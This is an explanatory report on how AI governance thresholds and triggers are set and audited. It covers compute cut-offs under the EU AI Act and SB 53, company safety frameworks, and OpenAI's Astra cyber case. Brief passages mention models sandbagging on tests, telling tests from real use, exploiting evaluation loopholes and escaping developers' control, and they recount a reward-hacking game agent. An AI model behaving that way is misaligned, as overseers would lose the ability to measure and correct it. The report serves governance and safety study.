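# Auditing the thresholds and triggers that govern AI systems

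## What a validity trigger is and why it needs its own check

A validity trigger is a pre-set condition that determines whether a governance claim or approval about an AI system still holds, or whether a stricter duty begins. For example, a law may apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, or a company may promise tighter security for any model that passes a certain test of hacking skill. Setting the condition in advance avoids an argument when the rule has to be applied, but it also shifts the risk of error to that earlier choice. If the condition is poorly chosen, the public can be left unprotected even when a developer follows the rule exactly.

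"Validity trigger" is not a standard term. People who write about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly speak of capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined model capabilities at which additional safety measures become necessary. Work on outdated evidence uses other terms. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating whole AI systems, attaches "invalidation triggers" to items of test evidence because a result supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period of the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) uses "revalidation triggers", and gives a new patient population as one example. Aviation engineers have "requalification triggers" for their software tools, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has "monitoring triggers", which call for re-examining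 the test rather than the model. What stops being valid differs from case to case (a permission, a test result, a tool), but the triggers are built the same way and fail in the same ways.

### Four kinds of trigger

A scope trigger determines whom a rule covers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this figure as a proxy for capability.

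An escalation trigger calls for stronger safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the day before. OpenAI's own rules require safeguards at the critical level while a model is still in development.

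Expiry triggers end an approval. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that under DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, a tool that changes has to qualify again, and an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier approval still applies. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly proposes a certificate for AI systems that is suspended or revoked when a system changes beyond its approved scope.

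An incident trigger makes a report due. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) provides for reports of serious incidents, so whether a report is due depends on what counts as serious. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) think California still has to make sure that the government gets enough information about such incidents.

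### Safety frameworks

Most escalation triggers for frontier models sit in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more have joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. It covers nine elements:

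| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in testing | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
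| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone who steals them has the model. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do.

Only six of the twelve policies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain all nine elements. Magic and xAI have capability thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation, and METR singles out both developers for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Their thresholds depend most on that commitment, because a low benchmark score means little if nobody tried hard to raise it.

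METR was counting which elements are present, not judging their quality. Aviation regulators insist on this distinction. Zietsman notes that under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the existence of evidence does not make it sufficient. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes companies' thresholds as a patchwork, produced ad hoc and with limited justification.

### The seven parts of a trigger

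The trigger behind the Astra announcement is the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Like any validity trigger, it has seven parts.

The *risk* here is severe harm from a new kind of cyberattack. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Critical level as capability that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Nobody can observe that risk directly, so OpenAI uses an *indicator*, which is the model's performance on cybersecurity evaluations combined with expert judgment. The *measurement* is running those evaluations, which OpenAI did internally over a few days in August. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary published when the policy came out, notes that the policy gives no details of the evaluations.

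The *cut-off* is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. It can be a number or a description in words. OpenAI's cut-off and Microsoft's thresholds are both descriptions, and Microsoft calls its thresholds qualitative and defends them as more flexible. OpenAI's August announcement also shows that a cut-off needs a rule for uncertain cases, since "we cannot rule it out" is a much easier standard to meet than "the model has reached it".

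At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management *makes the final decision*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. The *consequence* of crossing the Critical line is that OpenAI must have safeguards during development, though the April 2025 commentary found that the company had not yet specified what they would be.

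The last element is the *rule for amending* the trigger. OpenAI amended its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to move persuasion to other policies. After that, no level of persuasive ability in a model would trigger anything in the framework.

Each part can be mis-specified, meaning that the definition makes the trigger miss or misfire even when everyone acts in good faith. Somebody can also manipulate each part, deliberately changing whether the trigger fires without changing the risk to match.

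| Part | How it fails by error | How it fails by design |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The drafters overlook a kind of harm, so no trigger covers it. | A developer drops a risk from its framework as its models approach the threshold. |
| Indicator | Training compute stays low while better methods make the model dangerous. | A developer shifts its improvements to a stage of work that the indicator leaves out. |
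| Measurement | Testers give the model poor tools and record a poor score. | A developer submits a weakened version, or the model hides its ability (sandbagging). |
| Cut-off | The line sits above the level at which harm begins. | A developer picks a line that it knows its next models will not reach. |
| Person who decides | A reviewer misreads an ambiguous result. | Managers who want the release overrule the reviewer. |
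| Consequence | The prescribed safeguard does not work against the risk. | The drafters prescribe only what the developer was already doing. |
| Rule for amending | Nobody revises the line as the tests age. | A developer raises the line shortly before a model would cross it. |

Problems in the two columns often leave the same evidence. A cut-off that is too high looks the same on paper whether its author was careless or set it that way on purpose, so an auditor can often establish that a part is broken but not why.

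Sometimes part of a trigger is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy about capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic declined to set thresholds for these capabilities in advance and promised ongoing assessments instead, aiming to settle the matter in a later version. It reasoned that by the time models have these capabilities, stricter safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, for instance because defenders can use the same capabilities. This is honest about the uncertainty, but a risk with no cut-off and no consequence has no trigger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should agree on capability thresholds at the design stage and not debate them during the evaluation. Agreeing early helps because, once the results are in, everyone involved knows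 which cut-off would delay the release.

### Missed and false firing

A missed firing occurs when a trigger does not fire even though the condition it is meant to catch is present, and a false firing occurs when it fires without that condition. Adjusting the cut-off to reduce one error tends to increase the other, and the two are not equally easy to see.

In an invented example, a trigger screens 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It fires for 6 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so 9 of its 15 firings are false. Each false firing leaves a developer with a delayed product, a bill for safeguards and good reason to complain. The 4 dangerous models it missed are among the 85 for which it did not fire, and they look just like the other 81. Someone who judges the trigger by its visible record will see mostly false alarms and no apparent misses. The obvious reform is to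 raise the cut-off, which will produce more misses.

A missed firing therefore looks like safety until someone traces a harm back to it or re-examines the models that passed. The problem may be growing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

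False firings are not always easy to identify either. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or there may never have been much danger, and the outcome is the same in both cases. A developer's complaint is therefore good evidence that a firing was burdensome but rather weak evidence that it was mistaken.

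A developer can choose to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses by treating doubt as enough to fire a trigger. OpenAI's handling of Astra leaned this way. Eleven days after the first announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described only "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold, yet OpenAI was already citing that evidence as a reason to strengthen its safeguards. This approach seems right where a miss could be catastrophic, but it works only if the tests are good enough to raise a doubt.

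### Trigger audits and compliance audits

A compliance audit takes an organisation's triggers as given and checks whether the organisation followed them. A trigger audit checks whether the triggers themselves are well specified and resist manipulation. A recent proposal shows how a developer can pass the compliance audit while its trigger fails the trigger audit.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some concrete milestone. As the main indicator he proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average

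$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token (the word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8 and more of them expected at around 0.68 to 0.7.

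Suppose a developer adopts 0.70 as its limit. It trains a model to 0.72, stops there, and spends the next year teaching the model to reason at length before it answers. Such reasoning raises capabilities without lowering perplexity, which Pachocki lists among the metric's weaknesses. A compliance auditor recomputes the values from the training records, finds nothing below 0.70, and correctly passes the developer. A trigger auditor tests whether the model, with its new reasoning, can already do what the limit was meant to prevent. If it can, the trigger has failed, even though the developer was honest and followed the rules and the compliance file contains no sign of a problem.

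OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which might catch the reasoning model. Those evaluations would then be part of the trigger and need cut-offs of their own. Reuters, as relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), also found that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

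Existing law mostly lends itself to compliance audits. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. The developer chooses those thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by setting conditions on the triggers themselves. A signatory's risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. An auditor could fail a tier on either ground, but a tier could meet both conditions and still begin well past the point where the danger starts.

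OpenAI has asked California to separate two kinds of checks, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). In a letter of October 20, the company proposed an annual audit of whether developers follow their published rules and meet their legal duties, and a technical assessment of the evidence for a model's safety whenever serious risks appear in training, testing or internal use. This split is sensible, but the technical assessment examines the model, so it is not a trigger audit. The condition "whenever serious risks appear" is itself a trigger that somebody has to define and that may fail to fire.

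Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where they argue that auditors should be able to define evaluation metrics and criteria, not just validate those a company has preselected. Even a sound trigger would give a regulator only part of the information it needs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns policymakers against treating capability thresholds as complete assurance criteria and calls for evidence about behaviour and governance as well.

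### The case for independence, and against it

The company that sets and measures a trigger is often the company that is set back when it fires. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and wrote afterwards that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has announced an experimental rule under which, for 14 days after training a model that "advances the AI frontier", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the rule as an initial measure to slow AI-driven improvement of AI. Anthropic presumably also judges whether a model advances the frontier, and deciding that it does not would let the company use the model for that research two weeks sooner.

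Setting up a trigger can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. It takes many small judgments, such as which tasks to include, how long to let the model try, and what to do with a borderline score. Two answers are often equally defensible, but one is easier for the developer. If the same people keep choosing the easier one, the errors will not cancel out. Brundage and colleagues describe the general worry as companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. They add that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments by outsiders who rely on non-public information. Perplexity is again an example, since OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and third parties cannot verify them, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*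 (2026).

However, developers know their systems best. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a premise of SB 53. Because frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and has public bodies verify it. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house testers can also find a weakness during training, while there is time to fix it. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI made a public announcement about Astra within days of getting new test results, and it is hard to imagine an outside auditor without standing access doing the same.

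The Astra case also counts against a purely cynical view, since a developer fired its own trigger against its own interests. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the argument from incentives is mainly about the occasions when a trigger doesn't fire, and we can learn little about those from a public firing.

The importance of insiders' knowledge depends on which part of the trigger is being checked. It is close to indispensable for measurement, because an outsider who does not know how to get the best out of a model will underrate it. Other parts require much less of it. Anyone who can read the policy can tell whether it specifies a consequence, or whether management may raise a cut-off just before a release. Outsiders could even see the gap between perplexity and reasoning ability from a published blog post. But they need enough skill and access to challenge the measurements,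 and both are in short supply. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem if "trust but verify" is to involve substantial verification.

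## Whether the indicator tracks the risk

If an indicator stops tracking the risk it stands for, the trigger will fire for the wrong models, no matter how carefully the indicator is measured. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes this failure in legal rules that rely on a proxy (a word or number standing in for what the lawmaker cares about).

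### How a rule departs from its purpose

The article takes its vocabulary from AI safety research. The "ideal specification" is what a system's designers want, the "design specification" is the goal they write down, and the "revealed specification" is the goal that best describes what the finished system does. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game, so they rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to drive in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the race.

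A law has similar layers. It has a purpose, a text meant to serve that purpose, and the effects of how officials and courts interpret and enforce the text. Governance misspecification occurs when the effects fail to serve the purpose.

A rule is overinclusive if it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and underinclusive if it leaves out cases it ought to cover. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule "no vehicles in the park" can be either, depending on its purpose. If the purpose is to keep diesel fumes away from visitors, the rule is overinclusive because it also bans electric cars. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, the rule is underinclusive because anyone can carry a speaker in on foot. An overinclusive trigger fires when it shouldn't, and an underinclusive one fails to fire when it should. Some errors of both kinds may be acceptable for the sake of a simple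 rule. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but police can enforce it much more consistently than an instruction to drive safely.

One of the article's historical cases is close to today's AI rules because it also involves a limit on computing power. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to keep them from foreign weapons designers. Manufacturers abroad were soon selling faster machines, so the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then engineers had learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone could assemble as much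 power as they liked from machines below the limit. The government still kept the MTOPS controls until 2006, and according to the article they bore no real relation to their purpose for nearly seven years.

As long as the speed of a single machine still ranked computers by their usefulness to a weapons programme, officials could repair the rule by changing the number. Once clusters arrived, the ranking was wrong and no number would have worked. An auditor can tell these two faults apart by asking whether any value of the indicator would put most of the dangerous cases on one side and most of the harmless ones on the other. If so, the problem is the cut-off. If not, the indicator has failed, and moving the cut-off only changes which mistakes the trigger makes.

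The article advises drafters to avoid proxies where they can. The Sherman Act, the basis of US antitrust law, for example, prohibits combinations "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to apply the idea. Where a proxy is necessary, drafters should acknowledge that it is one and write the purpose into the rule, so that officials do not treat the number as the goal and courts can interpret the rule in light of its purpose. The article also recommends regular review and fast amendment, but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work and that agencies often treat existing review requirements as a box to tick. Fast amendment has a better precedent. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its chip export controls to Nvidia's modified chips and had the new rule in force within a week by waiving the usual 30-day wait.

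### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A provider whose model crosses the EU's cut-off of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. California's SB 53 has a cut-off ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that trains a model above that figure must report critical safety incidents, and if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework.

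*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for this kind of indicator. It starts from scaling laws, the regular relationship researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and the model's prediction error. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Because this link alone would not favour compute over a direct test of ability, the case for compute depends more on when and how people can measure it.

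A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training begins, but can test the model's abilities only once it exists. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would therefore take some 53,000 chip-weeks, for example 5,300 chips for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips never run at full speed for long. The EU's drafters relied on this predictability in the AI Act's preamble, reasoning that training takes considerable planning and advance allocation of compute, so a provider can know early that its model will cross the threshold (*Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

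Compute is also hard to dispute because it is a count, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning how the model works. It rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring it, but they think the details matter little when the compute used for the largest training runs is growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a developer far above the threshold, but for one whose total is near 10<sup>25</sup>, the counting method determines whether the law applies.

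### How compute comes apart from capability

Better algorithms weaken the link slowly. Suppose a given level of ability once took *C* operations and researchers have since found methods that are *k* times as efficient. The same ability now takes

$$C' = \frac{C}{k}$$

operations, and a cut-off that stays at *C* lets it through. If every developer gained the same *k*, a regulator could divide the cut-off by *k* and carry on. The fall can be steep, though. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, through cheaper hardware and better methods together. The article expects any compute threshold to become both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after it takes effect, because cheap hardware brings more developers over the line while models below it become more capable.

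Changes in how developers divide their compute do more damage. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is the later work of making it useful, and since about September 2024 it has included methods that teach a model to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined the effect in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most language models had until then received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. With the new methods, tripling the small post-training share helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training share. Setting pre-training at 100 units shows what this does to the indicator:

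| Developer's choice | Pre-training | Post-training | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Triple pre-training | 300 | 1 | 301 |
| Triple post-training | 100 | 3 | 103 |

The last two rows show similar gains in ability, but the total triples in one and rises by 2% in the other. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance.

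Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. According to the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend.

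Epoch AI's finding is an estimate, and it describes the exact numbers as uncertain. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 overall once experiments are included. But for a trigger, the direction of the difference matters more than the exact numbers, because any cut-off between the two totals would have covered the weaker model and excluded the stronger one. A contributor to the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that pre-training two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. That would place GPT-4.5 at 3 to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, above both legal cut-offs, and the two Chinese models below both. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute would be above the EU's cut-off and below California's. One forum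 estimate is weak evidence of where any particular model falls, but it does show that savings of the size Epoch AI describes could move a leading model across a legal cut-off.

GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would have meant a more than fiftyfold increase over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform rivals' best models. Ranking models by training compute therefore failed in both directions, at least for a while. Epoch AI expected the gap to narrow again because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of total compute, and it predicted that GPT-6 would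 probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability. The small model's compute total depends on how much of the large model's compute is counted. In an invented example, a developer trains a large model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The large model then writes a trillion tokens of training text for a small model, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The small model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The small model's total is 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less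 than a third of the EU's cut-off, but adding the large model's own training raises it to more than six times the cut-off.

The AI Act's preamble, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated it. Epoch AI raises the question of whether to count that training compute but does not settle it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports a related Commission rule under which a smaller variant counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did. This rule determines whether the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models apply, and the systemic-risk duties are additional.

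The EU's presumption counts only the computation used for training, not computation at run time. A reasoning model that spends 100,000 tokens on a problem may solve what it could not solve in 1,000, but its status under the presumption stays the same. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to circumvent because cutting it generally reduces a model's ability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". That condition does not hold in any of these cases, because the developer has changed the method or the way the model runs. Developers may do so without trying to avoid the threshold, since all of these techniques have ordinary commercial uses.

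### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They call compute an imperfect proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they argue that it should serve only as an "initial filter". When a model crosses the compute threshold, regulators should learn that it exists and its developer should have to examine its risks. More precise tools, such as capability evaluations, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator may impose precautions based on compute alone if developers can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

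Defenders of compute thresholds also compare compute with the alternatives. Direct risk estimates and capability tests track danger better, but nobody can easily obtain them before training, and users can be counted only after release. On this view, critics who show that compute is a poor measure of danger have missed its purpose, which is to give a crude warning early, since more accurate warnings arrive only once the model exists.

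This is a good answer to over-inclusion, because a filter can pass many harmless models to the next stage if that stage releases them with little effort. It is a weaker answer to under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the cut-off never reaches the next stage, and nobody has to run the evaluation that would reveal the mistake. Heim and Koessler say that other regulation partly covers risky low-compute models, and that regulators should add further metrics to the extent that scaling laws stop holding. Post-training has grown since they wrote, which is a reason to add those metrics now.

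It also weakens their recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute. They made it partly because fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model) usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a 1% share would equal pre-training in eight months. The EU's broader count is therefore the safer choice, though a small amount of well-used post-training can still add a lot of ability without raising the total much.

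The compute filter probably works better for finding companies than for sorting their models. A regulator ought to know about an organisation that can afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that organisation is likely to build the next dangerous model even if the model needs less compute. California's law already focuses partly on companies by adding a revenue test. Neither the compute filter nor the revenue test will find a small company with an unusually efficient method.

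### Capability wording and outcome wording

Replacing compute with a description of what a model can do removes one weak link, but capability is still a proxy for harm. Safety frameworks differ in how far they go beyond it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the wording of OpenAI's cyber thresholds from April 2025 with Google DeepMind's from September 2025. (Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold to compare.)

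OpenAI's High level, one step below the Critical level behind the Astra announcement, is based on capability. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which it can do by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could really use. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on outcomes. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. According to the paper, the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but a model can meet OpenAI's wording without meeting Google DeepMind's.

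Suppose a new model can find a usable flaw in common business software and write the code to exploit it, with no human help. That meets OpenAI's High level. Suppose also that, without generative AI, criminals would make 2,000 attempts a year on this kind of software, succeed in 5% of them and cause $1 million of damage each time, for a yearly total of $100 million. They can already buy flaws like these, but the slow work of collecting ransoms limits them. With the model, they make the same number of attempts but succeed in 6%, which raises the yearly damage to $120 million. The extra $20 million falls far short of "severe scale" on a natural reading, so Google DeepMind's threshold is not met.

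If the criminals then find a faster way to collect ransoms and use the model to make 40,000 attempts a year, the damage reaches $2.4 billion and crosses Google DeepMind's threshold, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer may not learn for months that the criminals' business has changed.

Thresholds worded in terms of outcomes are closer to what everyone wants to prevent, and they do not penalise a developer for an ability that changes little in the world. But no test of the model can settle whether it has crossed such a threshold. Somebody has to estimate how many attackers there are, what they could do without the model and how they would use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to translate both companies' wording into expected harm, and it describes its parameter values as illustrative judgments. A developer that wants to release a model can dispute much of such an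 estimate.

An auditor should also check whether the estimate of expected harm assumes that the developer's own safeguards are in place. If it does, the safeguards can keep the estimate below the trigger, and nothing then obliges the developer to maintain them. Wording the trigger in terms of capability avoids this problem because the model has the ability with or without safeguards. Capability wording seems the better choice for a trigger that outsiders must be able to check. The developer can then consider the likely harm when deciding what safeguards to apply.

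### Correcting a wrong classification in the EU

The AI Act anticipates that its compute line will misclassify some models. Crossing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP creates only a presumption. The underlying condition, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. On a literal reading, a provider whose model has such capabilities must notify the Commission even if it used less compute, though below the line there is no number to tell the provider that it has reached that point. The Act provides four ways of correcting an error:

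| Route | Error it addresses | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | A harmless model is above the line | The provider |
| Designation | A risky model is below the line, or its provider failed to notify | The Commission |
| Qualified alert | The Commission has overlooked a risky model | The scientific panel |
| Delegated act | The line or the indicator is out of date | The Commission |

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure for rebuttals. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must substantiate the argument, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the stricter class. Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines,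 the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A provider that cited only its small number of customers would seem to be offering the wrong kind of evidence.

The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act. Because impact counts, the Commission could designate a widely used model of moderate ability. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new, detailed and objective reasons. Article 52 contains no such review for a provider whose rebuttal failed.

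The scientific panel is a body of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). It can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). An alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the members (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), or 31 of the 60. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to designate the model.

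These routes are unlikely to correct both kinds of error equally well. A provider above the threshold knows that its model has been classified, holds all the evidence and has a commercial reason to contest the classification. For a model below the threshold, somebody in the AI Office or on the panel must first notice that it is unusually capable, often without the developer's internal test results, and then 31 experts or the Commission must act. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Auditors can use that list to back-test the presumption, since any listed model that used less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is one the presumption missed and another route identified.

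The Commission can correct the trigger itself through a delegated act, using powers the legislature has given it to amend details of a law. Article 51 directs it to amend the thresholds when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms let developers build a capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper computation brings smaller companies over it, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise it.

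A single number cannot satisfy both, but the same power lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, compute should be supplemented in this way, and thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Adding a capability indicator would address the GPT-5 problem directly, whereas lowering the compute threshold would cover more models of every kind and still rank some of them wrongly.

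The EU's first amendments to the Act, the AI Omnibus, left the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect that day and kept the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of these models began on 2 August, and the AI Office first used them on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent formal requests for information, some about safety and security and others to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright.

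The scientific panel, appointed in June, held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and the panel's discussions on 23 November, but does not mention a qualified alert, a designation or a change to the compute threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are so prominent that the AI Office did not need a compute threshold to find them. A harder case for these powers would be a capable model that a little-known company had trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

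## Whether the cut-off is in the right place

A trigger can fire too late even when its indicator ranks AI systems correctly, because the cut-off can be above the point at which unacceptable harm begins. To justify a cut-off, its author has to state how much harm is tolerable, build a risk model that explains how an AI system's abilities lead to harm and estimates how much, and then choose an indicator for those abilities. The cut-off is the value of the indicator at which the expected harm reaches the tolerable amount. If nobody has stated that amount, even excellent tests cannot show that the cut-off is too high or too low.

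### What developers say they will tolerate

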